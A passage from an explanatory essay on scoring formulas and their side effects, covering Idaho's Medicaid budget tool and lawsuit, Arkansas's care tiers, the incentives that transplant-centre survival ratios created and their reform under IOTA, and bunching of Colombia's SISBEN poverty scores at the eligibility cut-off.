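The department argued that 733 records were statistically sufficient. A random sample of that size could be enough to estimate an average. If individual costs have a standard deviation of $20,000, the standard error of the average would be about $740. But these records were not a random sample, because whether a record remained in the data depended on how well an office had kept it. The department's research analyst found that people from the region around Caldwell, which had been changing its database, were substantially underrepresented. The court added that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and that quality control was poor.

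Cleaner records would still have shown Medicaid's past spending on each person, which is a proxy for need. The hospital cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also used spending as a proxy for need.

### An average used as a ceiling

Suppose that the formula has none of these faults. Six people give identical answers, and their needs average exactly the $40,000 that the software predicts:

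| Person | Care needed | Budget | Unspent | Unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $28,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 | – |
| B | $34,000 | $40,000 | $6,000 | – |
| C | $38,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 | – |
| D | $42,000 | $40,000 | – | $2,000 |
| E | $46,000 | $40,000 | – | $6,000 |
| F | $52,000 | $40,000 | – | $12,000 |

The prediction is calibrated, yet half the group cannot buy the care they need. This happens whenever the errors are symmetric around the prediction, however small they are. A better model would reduce the amounts in the last column but still leave three people short. The state keeps A's unspent $12,000 rather than passing it to F.

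The department defended the tool with statistics showing that the average participant used less than the authorised budget. A ceiling alone produces that result. The six people are authorised to spend $40,000 each and spend $36,667 on average, because those who need less spend less and those who need more have to stop at $40,000. The court answered that averages reveal little about particular people, and that hundreds of participants can have too little money even if the average participant has enough.

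The department's own estimates of how many people had too little were well below half. A programme manager thought about 15% (540 people) might need a larger budget, and the research analyst said up to 10% (360 people). The budgets may have been set above the average need. If needs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $8,000, budgets about $8,300 above the average would leave only 15% of people short.

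Uneven needs could also explain the low share, and that would be worse. If nine people each need $34,000 of care and a tenth person needs $94,000, the average is again $40,000. Budgets set at that average leave only 10% of the group short, but that one person lacks $54,000 of care. Nobody could say which explanation was right, because the department had never checked how many people received too little.

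Department staff knew they should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. However, refitting it to what people spent under the ceiling would have lowered the predictions each time, just like retraining on shortened nursing-home stays. For the six people, the new prediction would have been $36,667, which would have been too little for four of them.

### What the appeal had to do

A formula like this can be tolerable if people with unusual needs can get their budgets raised. In the example, D, E and F would have to appeal and win another $20,000 between them. Total spending would then rise from $220,000 to $240,000, the amount the model predicted for the group. A state that budgeted for that amount could afford to grant every justified appeal, as long as A, B and C left their surpluses unspent.

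Idaho once had a review of this kind, called reconsideration, in which a staff member looked again at the software's figure. Staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. This doesn't mean that 62% of all budgets were too low, for the same reason that reversed nursing-home denials don't reveal the overall error rate. The result is compatible with the department's estimate that 10% to 15% of budgets were inadequate, if people with inadequate budgets were roughly 9 to 15 times as likely as others to get a review.

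The department later replaced reconsideration with an "informal review" by one of two programme managers, who could add money only if the person needed it for "health and safety". The legislature had imposed that test in 2011, but neither it nor the department had defined it, so the manager relied on her own judgment. Discretion thus moved from an assessor who had met the person to two managers who read the file. They did not give reasons when they refused. About two-thirds of participants, those eligible for certain intensive services, could also ask for a separate "exception review".

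At a hearing, the officer could uphold the decision or send it back, but could not change the budget. Participants could look at the SIB-R booklet beforehand, but the department refused to let them use it as evidence, even though its scores helped set the budget. Assessors added up points from many pages by hand and copied them onto worksheets, and a mistake of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

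The booklet's publisher, which held the copyright, had asked for secrecy partly to prevent "teaching to the test". The concern is reasonable, since a family that knows how many dollars each answer is worth has a reason to describe a relative's worst day. But secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to find and correct. As a compromise, the court proposed letting participants use the scoring pages under a protective order that would keep the pages from circulating.

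Most participants could not have managed an appeal alone. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator who had helped with appeals, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. A hearing took two to four hours, and collecting documents and preparing witnesses took many more. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and 859 people had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. The state had once paid coordinators to argue for a participant's unmet needs, but it deleted that duty from its rules in 2009. A programme manager replied "I'm not aware that we do anything" when asked how the department made sure that appeals were filed for people whom nobody volunteered to help.

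### The court's reasoning

The plaintiffs based their case on the constitutional right to due process, which limits how a state may take away a person's property. An appeals court had held in 2015 that Medicaid benefits count as property. In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill therefore applied the Supreme Court's usual test, which weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

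The judge treated the formula and the appeal as parts of one system. Because the tool would give 10% to 15% of people inadequate budgets, the department had to test it regularly and provide an appeal that could correct the errors, and it had done neither. He held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. The appeal's own failures, including the undefined standard, the unexplained refusals and the withheld booklet, also violated due process.

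He gave the department 90 days to file four plans: to improve the tool and test it regularly, to define "health and safety", to let participants challenge the booklet, and to make sure a competent person had agreed to help each participant who appealed.

The plaintiffs did not win on every point. They had argued that any budget-driven cut in medically necessary services would breach disability law by putting them at risk of having to enter an institution. The judge replied that this depended on the facts of each case and that all public benefits have budget limits. He accepted that Idaho could use a formula and said that he was "not requiring perfection".

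The department might have found some of the tool's faults earlier. A programme manager said that the department had always meant to test the tool, but that its lawyers advised it to stop testing and improving the tool during the lawsuit.

### Ten years of waiting for a replacement

The department at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs. Court orders made the department disclose the formula and stopped the cuts. In 2014 the judge extended the halt on cuts to everyone in the programme, which restored about $16 million in assistance, Boise State Public Radio reported in *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014).

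In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016), the department promised to replace the tool, with a goal of finishing within 24 months. The new model would assign people to levels of support and attach a budget to each level and type of home, rather than predict each person's cost. Until it was ready, the department would keep using the old tool, but each person would receive the highest budget they had received since July 2011 unless the tool produced a higher one.

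This meant that the forecast, which had capped budgets, could now only raise them. The change protects people who were in the programme before the cuts. Someone who joined in 2018 has no earlier budget, so they get the highest figure the tool has produced since then and have to appeal if that is too low.

A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three assessments, and the department chose the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A). In a memo on choosing an assessment, the Human Services Research Institute, the consultancy both sides had agreed on, listed quick implementation among Idaho's needs. But the department missed that goal, and then missed a court deadline of June 2022.

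The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) recounts that Idaho had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic, and that the department said federal officials would then let it introduce the new assessment only alongside the old one. The department chose to wait until that condition expired in March 2024. Meanwhile, the plaintiffs asked to see the SIS-A user's manual and its publisher refused, which led to a dispute like the earlier one over the SIB-R booklet. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the court ruled in 2023 that setting budgets with the scale while hiding its manual "defies logic". The publisher stopped working with the state, and the department had to look for another assessment.

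In March 2025 Judge Winmill held the department in contempt for delaying without asking for a later deadline, though he called part of its defence "a close call". He ordered it to pay a year of the plaintiffs' legal costs for monitoring the settlement. The plaintiffs also wanted budgets, in the meantime, to equal the cost of whatever services the department approved in a person's care plan, with the old tool used only for people who chose it. This would have largely ended the forecast's role until the permanent replacement was ready. The department warned of higher costs, waiting lists and caps, and the judge refused the request because he thought it would delay the replacement.

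A special master, an outside expert appointed by the court, now oversees the search for a replacement. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare as "back to square one" in January 2026. A final recommendation on a new assessment followed in February. In October 2026 the department's *What's New* page announced a "LON Pilot" and a further report by the special master, but it lists no launch of a finished replacement. The department's page *About the KW Lawsuit* says budgets will stay at their highest level since July 2011 until the new model is ready.

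### Arkansas sorted people into tiers

Arkansas had let its nurses decide how much care people received. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) describes Bradley Ledgerwood, an alderman in the town of Cash, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and change position. Based on a nurse's assessment, Medicaid paid for his parents to care for him 56 hours a week.

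In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care each person received. A nurse still visited and filled in a standard questionnaire, but software used the answers to place the person in one of a fixed set of tiers, each with its own number of hours. Many people lost hours although their condition had not improved.

Idaho's software produced a dollar amount that analysts could later compare with what a person's care cost. The Arkansas tool classified people into tiers instead of forecasting anything, so no later event can prove a placement wrong. Reviewers can check whether the Arkansas tool applied its own definitions correctly. They can also dispute whether the state attached enough hours to a tier, but that is more a question of policy than of accuracy.

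In Idaho, a wrong answer changes the budget by the amount attached to that answer. With tiers, the same mistake changes nothing unless it moves the person across a cut-off. Suppose that neighbouring tiers provide 25 and 35 hours of help a week. If a nurse understates one difficulty, a person just above the cut-off could lose ten hours a week, while someone in the middle of the higher tier would lose none.

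During the litigation, errors also emerged in how the software itself handled diabetes and cerebral palsy, the condition that Ledgerwood has. A nurse could see that a man with cerebral palsy was unable to lift a spoon, but under the new system she had no discretion to restore hours that the software had wrongly removed.

Ledgerwood and others sued in state court, arguing mainly that the state had adopted the algorithm without giving the public proper notice. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against it in 2017, and a trial judge struck down the rule in 2018. These rulings concerned how the state had made the rule, whereas the Idaho court had found the tool itself too unreliable. In 2019 Arkansas moved to a different assessment and gave nurses back part of the decision by having them calculate hours from standard times for tasks such as bathing and dressing.

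### Equal answers and equal needs

Idaho wanted a formula because it faced pressure from a growing Medicaid programme. Enrolment rose from about 185,000 in 2008 to 228,897 in 2012, according to Boise State Public Radio. Idaho law requires services to stay within the budget set for each person. Arkansas wanted a formula because, it said, different nurses awarded different hours of care to similar people.

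The tools give the same award to any two people with identical answers. People with identical needs may still get different awards, because assessors must choose between "assistance" and "total support". A convincing test would have two assessors separately assess the same people, then compare how much their awards differ under the formula and under the old system. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho reports no such comparison in its 2016 decision, and the department had never tested whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily. The cuts and the software errors do not show that the formulas were less consistent than the nurses, because a formula can set awards too low for everyone and still be more consistent.

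More equal awards might also leave people further from what they need. In the six-person example, everyone gets the same budget, which covers 143% of A's needs but only 77% of F's. The six people's needs have a standard deviation of about $7,800. As with overrides of a nursing-home forecast, an assessor who set each budget separately would come closer to those needs than the formula only if her typical error were smaller than that, and her awards would still be less consistent. In Idaho, the 62% rate of raised budgets suggests that reviewers often saw needs the software had missed, but nobody checked whether the new amounts were closer to what people needed.

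## Transplant centres judged against predicted survival

A model predicts how likely each patient at an American transplant centre is to die or lose the new organ within a year, and assessors compare the centre's results with the sum of these predictions. From 2007 to 2019, a centre that did much worse than predicted could lose its Medicare funding, so it had a reason to consider its own record whenever it accepted a patient or an organ. Unlike Idaho's formula, which set how much officials paid for each person, the predictions do not determine how a surgeon treats a particular patient. Most of the research concerns kidney transplants.

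### From individual predictions to a ratio

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, makes the predictions. Ng (2024), in *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers*, explains that it uses Cox regression, a standard method for estimating how quickly an event happens to people with different characteristics. The inputs include the recipient's age and diabetes, the donor's cause of death and how well their tissues match. For each patient the model gives a probability *p* of failure within a year, and the expected number of failures for a centre with *n* patients is the sum:

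*E* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of failures that occurred divided by *E*. The registry calculates it separately for deaths and for graft failures (loss of the transplanted organ). Each centre gets a report every six months, covering a rolling two-and-a-half-year period, according to CMS's *Survey and Cert Letter 16-24*.

The model leaves out features of the centre because adjusting for them would hide the differences in quality that the ratio is meant to measure. The registry fits the model to results from all centres, so the expected number reflects average care across the country. If every centre improved by the same proportion, their ratios would be unchanged once the registry refitted the model.

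### The criteria of 2007

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, had previously relied on centres to report their own problems and on patients to complain. It acknowledged in *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007) that it had lacked explicit criteria for withdrawing a centre's approval. The national network that allocates organs also monitored survival, but according to Ng it had only twice recommended that the government decertify a centre.

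Under the new rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out, a centre's survival was unacceptable if it was below the expected rate and the number of deaths or graft failures crossed all three of these thresholds:

- observed minus expected is greater than 3
- observed divided by expected is greater than 1.5
- the one-sided p-value, the probability that an average centre would have at least this many failures by chance, is less than 0.05.

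A flagged centre had to set up a quality improvement programme. If Medicare flagged it again within 30 months, it risked losing its certification and Medicare funding, though it could argue mitigating circumstances. Medicare was the main insurer for about 60% of the patients in Ng's data, so few kidney programmes could have survived without its funding. Private insurers tend to use similar figures when deciding which hospitals their members may attend.

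CMS later relaxed its enforcement without changing the regulation. According to the American Society of Transplantation's notice *CMS Issues Memo on Revised Guidelines for Solid Organ Transplant Program Outcomes*, CMS told inspectors in 2016 to distinguish serious deficiencies from lesser ones, and a programme with only a lesser deficiency was generally in no danger of losing Medicare. From January 2017, CMS contacted programmes about their outcomes only if the ratio was above 1.85, as Schwartz explains in *CMS Regulatory Changes*. The other two thresholds stayed the same.

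### Nine failures where the model expected five

Suppose a centre performs 100 transplants in the reporting period, the model expects 5 failures, and 9 occur. If failures are independent and the centre is exactly average, the number of failures roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of how often rare events occur by chance. The probability of nine or more is then

1 − (sum of e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / *k*! for *k* from 0 to 8) = 0.068

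| Test | Threshold | 9 failures | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed minus expected | more than 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Observed divided by expected | more than 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| One-sided p-value | less than 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| Result | | Not flagged | Flagged |

The centre has 80% more failures than expected but is not flagged, because about 7 in every 100 average centres of its size would do at least this badly by chance alone. A tenth failure would have triggered a flag. About 3 in 100 average centres would have ten or more failures, so over five separate reporting periods an average centre would have a 15% chance of being flagged at least once.

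The same test misses many poor centres. Medicare would flag the centre in only 22% of periods if its patients' true risk were one and a half times the expected risk, and in 54% if it were double. A ratio based on a handful of failures cannot reliably distinguish poor care from chance, and a stricter threshold would flag more average centres along with the poor ones.

The change to 1.85 would not have helped this centre, because its tenth failure would put it above both the old and new limits. The change mattered for large centres, since the old rule flagged a centre with 20 expected failures at 31 failures and the new rule flagged it at 38.

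### Better ratios without better care

The calculation includes only patients who receive a transplant, so the centre's ratio does not change if somebody dies on the waiting list or never gets onto it. A centre can therefore improve its ratio by refusing riskier patients or organs, or by removing patients from the list before a suitable kidney arrives.

Centres have wide discretion to decline organs. When the allocation system offers a kidney for a particular patient, the centre has an hour to decide and need not tell the patient if it declines. Ng quotes Lloyd Ratner, a transplant surgeon at Columbia, who told The New York Times in 2012 that after a couple of bad outcomes "you can always find a reason to turn organs down".

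Risk adjustment should in principle remove any advantage in refusing high-risk patients. A patient with a 20% predicted risk adds 0.2 to a centre's expected failures and, if the prediction is calibrated, an average of 0.2 to its observed failures. A centre could treat only such patients and still keep a ratio of observed to expected failures of 1, provided its care was average.

This protection weakens when surgeons know of risks that the model omits. Suppose ten of the 100 patients are frail in ways the data do not record, so the model gives each a 5% risk of failure when the true risk is 25%. Refusing them removes 2.5 actual failures on average but only 0.5 expected ones. The example centre would go from 9 failures against 5 expected to 6.5 against 4.5, and its ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.44, although the other 90 patients received the same care. Participants in a 2012 conference on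 the reports asked for more data on recipients' other illnesses for this kind of reason. They also wanted to exclude patients in approved experimental protocols from the models that identify poor performers, since centres might otherwise avoid anything new.

Even with a perfectly calibrated model, a centre near the threshold has a reason to refuse patients. If it has nine failures and 5 expected, accepting a patient with a 5% risk of failure carries a 5% chance of a tenth, compared with 20% for a patient with a 20% risk. Accepting the higher-risk patient raises the expected number to 5.2, but a tenth failure would still trigger a flag. If the centre accepted three such patients and all did well, the expected number would reach 5.6 and a later tenth failure would not trigger one. The chance of all three doing well is only 51%, so refusing everyone until the period ends is safer for the centre.

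Medicare is also less likely to flag a centre with poor results if it performs fewer transplants, because the statistical test has less data. If patients have 1.8 times the expected risk, Medicare flags a centre in 41% of periods if it performs 100 transplants and in 30% if it performs 50. An average centre gains nothing by performing fewer, since its results become more erratic. The regulation also required an average of ten transplants a year, which limited how far a centre could cut its numbers.

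Some of this caution may have been a mistake even from the centres' point of view. AST's *Keeping our "Eye on the Prize"* criticises centres that respond to a flag by restricting patients or donors with a particular risk factor, without checking whether that factor affects their measured performance. In national data, accepting higher-risk kidneys does not appear to have been a major cause of poor ratings. But a centre's behaviour depends on what its surgeons believe about the model, and many surgeons did not trust it.

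### What flagged centres did

Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2013), in *The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume*, followed 203 adult kidney centres through six consecutive reports, from January 2007 to July 2009. They classed 46 centres (23%) as low performing because their one-year survival was significantly worse than expected in at least one report, a looser definition than Medicare's three criteria. Volume fell by an average of 22.4 transplants at these centres and rose by 7.8 at the others.

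Risk avoidance probably explains only part of this. Low-performing centres did use fewer kidneys that had spent a long time in cold storage, as a centre trying to avoid failures would. But their transplants from living donors, which are usually the safest, also fell. They also treated fewer privately insured patients, which suggests that insurers or the patients themselves were going elsewhere. A struggling centre might also slow down to fix its problems, as a regulator would want.

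*Wait List Removals and Transplant Rates Are Significantly Associated with Transplant Center Performance Oversight* (Schold, Buccini and colleagues, 2016) examined records of 315,796 kidney candidates from 2007 to 2014. Centres with at least one low rating removed patients from the waiting list as "too sick" or for "other" reasons at a rate of 68.0 per 1,000 years of follow-up, compared with 44.6 at other centres. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the rate was 59% higher at the low-rated centres, and it rose with the number of low ratings.

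Patients removed by those centres had a death rate after removal 10% lower than those removed by other centres. The rate should have been higher if the centres simply had sicker patients than the records showed. Within the same centres, removals rose by 28.6 per 1,000 years of follow-up after a low rating, transplants fell by 11.9, and deaths among removed patients fell by 67.5. This pattern is hard to explain unless the centres had begun to remove healthier people, though "other" is a broad category that could include some overdue tidying of the lists.

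The effect looks milder in national transplant data. White, Zinsser and colleagues (2015) found that between 2006 and 2011 volume fell by 38%, or 766 transplants, at programmes that remained out of compliance with Medicare's rules. Their transplants from "expanded criteria" donors, who are older or have certain medical problems, fell by 55%. Volume at compliant programmes rose by 6%, or 638 transplants, so the net loss across the two groups was 128. Transplants became riskier overall because recipients were older and more often obese. White and colleagues concluded that centres had not systematically moved away from riskier kidneys or marginal candidates.

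Their result does not contradict the findings on flagged centres, because the national figures barely change if one hospital refuses a 68-year-old and another accepts him. But he still has to find the second hospital and be well enough to go through its assessment.

Stith and Hirth (2016), in *The Effect of Performance Standards on Health Care Provider Behavior*, tried to separate the effect of publishing the ratings from the effect of enforcing them. They studied 266 kidney centres between 2001 and 2012, including several years when poor ratings carried no serious penalty. Publication alone had no effect. Once Medicare enforced the standard, underperforming centres performed fewer transplants and selected healthier patients, and the quality of care did not improve. Stith and Hirth argue that because kidneys are scarce, centres with long queues do not need good ratings to attract patients,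 so only a penalty can change their behaviour, and selecting patients may be easier than improving care.

### Refusals before any flag

These studies look mainly at centres after a bad report. Ng asked whether the threat of one was enough to change how often centres accepted kidney offers. Surgeons had described using Medicare's published model to track their own ratio between reports, so Ng reconstructed this ratio from the records of kidney offers between 2003 and 2012, leaving out 2007. The study compared how often centres accepted offers at each level of the ratio before and after the rule. Centres with a ratio below 0.5 served as the comparison group because they had little risk of a bad report; only 33 of 1,137 such cases ended the six-month period at 1.5 or more.

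Acceptance of kidney offers fell as the ratio rose. Just below the threshold of 1.5, it was 6.1 percentage points (22%) lower than it would otherwise have been, and centres were turning down offers of every kind. Further from the threshold, they were more selective. When the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.0, acceptance fell by 5.8 points for high-risk combinations of patient and kidney and by 1.1 points for low-risk combinations, though the smaller fall could be due to chance.

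Small centres reacted more strongly than large ones, as expected from the calculation with ten failures. When the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.3, their acceptance rate was 9.3 percentage points lower, while that of large centres hardly changed. Ng had to assume that surgeons calculated the ratio roughly as the study does. If many did not, the response among those who watched it closely was probably larger than estimated.

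The kidneys that cautious centres refused seem mostly to have gone to other patients. The share of recovered kidneys that went unused stayed roughly stable over the period, and Ng concludes that the rule mainly redistributed kidneys. Patients lower on the list received kidneys that would otherwise have gone to patients higher up. This limits the total harm, but it also means that a patient's chance of a transplant depended on whether the local centre had recently had a run of bad luck.

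### Whether survival improved

The rule was meant to keep more transplant patients alive. The death rate in the first year after a deceased-donor kidney transplant fell by about five percentage points between 2003 and 2012, but Ng points out that medical technology and surgeons' skill were also improving, so the decline cannot be credited to the rule.

Ouayogodé (2019) compared low-performing centres with average ones between 2003 and 2010. After the rule, graft failures within a year fell by 2 percentage points per six-month period at the low performers. This could reflect better care, but it could equally reflect lower-risk patients and organs, as Ouayogodé notes, because the same centres registered 15% fewer patients on their waiting lists and 12% of transplants shifted away from them. Part of the improvement might also have happened without any response to the rule, through the regressional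 form of Goodhart's law, since an average centre with ten failures in one period would typically have about five in the next.

Ng's test avoids some of these problems by following every patient who received a first kidney offer, including those whose centre declined it. Deaths within a year of the offer did not change noticeably as centres came closer to the threshold. Deaths among patients who had a transplant did not change noticeably either, after adjusting for patient characteristics. So there is little sign that the threat improved care or that the refusals caused deaths.

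The estimates are too imprecise to settle either point. Just below the threshold, deaths after an offer fell by an estimated 0.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so the data are also consistent with one extra death per hundred patients. A year is also a short time to judge a refusal, since someone who stays on dialysis may lose several years of life later.

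A transplant centre could meet its standard by treating fewer people, because the ratio excluded patients it turned away, whereas English emergency departments could at least meet their four-hour limit by treating people faster.

### The repeal of 2019

In September 2019 CMS stopped requiring transplant centres to submit data on outcomes and volume to renew their Medicare approval. The change was part of a wider rule to reduce paperwork, but CMS also said it would increase access to transplants, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS releases final rule to reduce administrative burden*. This implies that the thresholds had been preventing some transplants. CMS presented the change as part of its response to a presidential order on kidney health, according to the American Society of Transplant Surgeons, which welcomed the decision in *CMS Removes Outcomes Requirement for Transplant Center Re-approval*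 (2019).

The registry still published the ratios, private insurers could still use them to choose hospitals, and the organ network still reviewed programmes with poor results. In July 2022 the network replaced its one-year measure with two others (Malamon, Ho and colleagues, 2023, *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance metrics*). One covers graft survival in the first 90 days, and the other covers the rest of the first year for grafts that survive the first 90 days. Both compare a programme's failure rate with the rate expected for its patients, so surgeons still had a reason to protect their programme's record when deciding whether to accept a doubtful kidney.

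### Paying for more transplants

Removing a penalty for failure does not reward a centre for accepting more patients. In *Regulation and Accountable Care in Kidney Transplantation*, Schold had suggested measures that encourage growth alongside those that track outcomes. CMS adopted this idea in the Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) model, which began on 1 July 2025 and runs for six years. About a third of the transplantable kidneys recovered each year go unused, according to *The Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Evaluation* (2026), an announcement by AIR, the research institute evaluating the scheme.

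Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that CMS had selected 103 hospitals, whose participation is compulsory. Each gets a score out of 100 based on how many kidney transplants it performs, how often it accepts offers, and how many grafts survive. A high score earns up to $15,000 for each eligible Medicare transplant. From the second year, a low score costs up to $2,000 per transplant. A hospital with 100 eligible transplants could gain up to $1.5 million or lose up to $200,000. Under the old rule, a hospital gained nothing from another successful transplant but risked losing its whole transplant programme.

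In the first year the survival measure had no risk adjustment, so it still favoured safer patients, though the reward for volume created an opposing incentive. CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* describes the changes from July 2026. The survival measure now adjusts for risk, using a version of the registry's methods, and is worth up to 20 of the 100 points. It has eight bands, and a programme that drops one band loses at most five points. A programme can no longer be closed for missing a cut-off.

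The update also requires centres to tell Medicare patients within ten days of becoming ineligible for organ offers, and to give the reason. This would make quiet removals like those in the waiting-list study harder. But CMS dropped a requirement for centres to review the offers they had declined on a patient's behalf, according to its *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions*, so patients may still not know about kidneys their centre declined for them.

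At least one participant describes the incentive as CMS intended it. Joshua Liggett, a quality specialist at UC San Diego Health, said in UNOS's *IOTA Dashboard brings kidney transplant performance data into focus*, "We need to be using as many organs as we possibly can." He added that the scores had prompted his hospital to re-examine how it treats patients after surgery.

The first results are consistent with this. *Nephrologists Weigh Wins, Losses From 5 Years of Value-Based Kidney Care* (McNulty, 2026) reports an analysis that the transplant physician Syed Ali Husain presented in October 2026. In the scheme's first nine months, transplants rose by 5% at 97 participating centres and fell by 3% at 80 non-participating centres. Husain, who works at a participating centre, thinks the penalty is still too small to change the behaviour of centres that doubt they can improve.

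CMS chose the participants at random, so this comparison is much more trustworthy than the studies of flagged centres. But both groups draw on the same supply of kidneys. If participants accepted organs that would otherwise have gone to the other 80 centres, the scheme caused some of the 3% fall, and the eight-point gap overstates the number of extra transplants. If the two groups started with equal volumes, total transplants rose by only 1%. Centres paid for volume may also accept kidneys they should refuse, the opposite of the old danger, and this needs monitoring. One-year survival for the last patients in those nine months will not be known until spring 2027.

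## Scores near a cut-off in Colombian welfare and American mortgages

Transplant centres became more cautious as their results approached a threshold, but each centre had only a few failures to study. The effects of a cut-off are easier to see in scores that cover millions of people. In Colombia, many families' answers to a poverty survey changed so that their scores fell below the line for benefits. American mortgage lenders seem to have checked applicants less carefully once their credit scores reached 620.

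### How Colombia scored poverty

Colombia's spending on social programmes doubled between 1992 and 1996, and the government wanted the money to reach the poor. Income is hard to verify where many people work informally, so the government built an index from facts an interviewer could collect at a family's home. The index, SISBEN (from the Spanish for "system for identifying potential beneficiaries"), ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100 for the richest. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 many other programmes used the index.

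In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) studied the first version, which municipalities used from 1994 to 2003. Their earlier draft (2010) covers about 18 million people in towns and cities and gives figures for each year.

Like Idaho's budget formula, the score was a simple sum. A family received points for 14 items, which Camacho and Conover's web appendix lists in full. Four of them were:

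| Item | Lowest answer | A middle answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Dirt: 0 | Cement: 3.70 | Rugs, polished wood or marble: 6.89 |
| Toilet | None: 0 | Latrine: 2.45 | Connected to a sewer: 6.83 |
| Appliances | None: 0 | Up to three basic ones: 2.14 | Three or four, with a washing machine: 4.72 |
| Income per person | Under 15% of the minimum wage: 0 | 35–50%: 3.54 | Over four times the minimum wage: 13.74 |

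One answer could decide whether a family qualified for insurance. A family with 50 points and a cement floor would qualify if the interviewer recorded a dirt floor instead, because a dirt floor lowers the score by 3.7 points.

According to a 2010 policy note from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, the index's designers set the points using principal component analysis, which condenses characteristics that tend to occur together into a single number. Idaho's points, by contrast, came from past costs. No later event could prove a Colombian family's score wrong, so the evidence of manipulation comes from patterns across many scores.

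The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring software. Each municipality decided when to hold its interviews, and its own staff entered the answers.

### More interviews, then lower scores

In the first years, many people believed that anyone who was interviewed would get benefits. Interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most clearly before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since a family interviewed in an election year might well have been poor.

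Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people had scores of 47 or just below than scores just above. Camacho and Conover graphed the percentage of people at each score and measured the drop at the cut-off. In every year up to 1997, the drop was between 0.02 and 0.08 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001, and it stayed above 1.5 until the first version ended.

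### How to detect bunching

Researchers can look for bunching in scores as the economists did with England's four-hour limit, by comparing the counts near the cut-off with a smooth curve fitted to the rest. The following counts are invented:

| Score | Families the curve predicts | Families recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 960 | 970 | +10 |
| 45 | 970 | 1,010 | +40 |
| 46 | 980 | 1,130 | +150 |
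| 47 (last eligible score) | 990 | 1,390 | +400 |
| 48 | 1,000 | 670 | −330 |
| 49 | 1,010 | 820 | −190 |
| 50 | 1,020 | 950 | −70 |
| 51 | 1,030 | 1,020 | −10 |

Chance alone typically moves a count of about 1,000 by 30 or so. The differences at 44 and 51 are small enough to be chance, but those at 47 and 48 are more than ten times as large as chance would usually produce. The 600 extra families below the line match the 600 missing above it, which suggests that about 600 scores moved down by a few points. If nobody were missing above the line, the extra families might simply be poor people who had decided to apply.

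Camacho and Conover used a variant of this method. They fitted a separate curve to the scores on each side of 47 and measured the gap between the two curves at 47.

Neither version of the test can identify which families have false scores, or who changed them. Both also miss manipulation that moves people far past the line. In one municipality, the records showed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods interviewed on a single day, all with a score of 31. They had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk. This is much stronger evidence of fraud than a bump at 47, but these people add nothing to the bump because 31 is too far below it.

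Other tests therefore matter as much as the count at the cut-off. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of respondents in a 1993 national household survey. They also recalculated everyone's score from the recorded answers. The number of people still dropped at 47, so in most places somebody had changed the answers, and the software had then calculated the scores from them.

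In 720 municipalities, some of the income points did not match the formula. The software asked the clerk to enter the year's minimum wage, and a clerk who entered too high a figure, by accident or on purpose, made every family look poorer. For a family whose income per person was 40% of the minimum wage, doubling the wage would have cut the score by 2.7 points. An error like this shifts a whole town's scores and does not necessarily cause bunching.

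Camacho and Conover also considered innocent explanations. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but that would have shifted scores generally, not created a drop at exactly 47. They applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which respondents had no benefits at stake, and found no drop in any of them. The formula did not favour scores below the line either, since the number of answer combinations producing each score changed smoothly around 47. Municipalities might have become better at finding poor neighbourhoods, but the mix of neighbourhoods they visited hardly changed.

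The drop also appeared within months of the formula reaching local officials, which is hard to explain without manipulation. This is a case of adversarial Goodhart with an unusually clear starting date.

### Close elections

To explain why officials would lower scores, Camacho and Conover model a mayor who can win votes by making more people eligible. Suppose the mayor lowers the scores of a share *p* of the people above the cut-off. The gain in votes is proportional to *p*, but the cost, which includes the risk of exposure, is *c* × *p*²/2 and so grows faster. The mayor stops where a further false score would cost as much as it gains, which gives

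*p* = *k* × *R* × *b* × (share of people above the cut-off) / *c*

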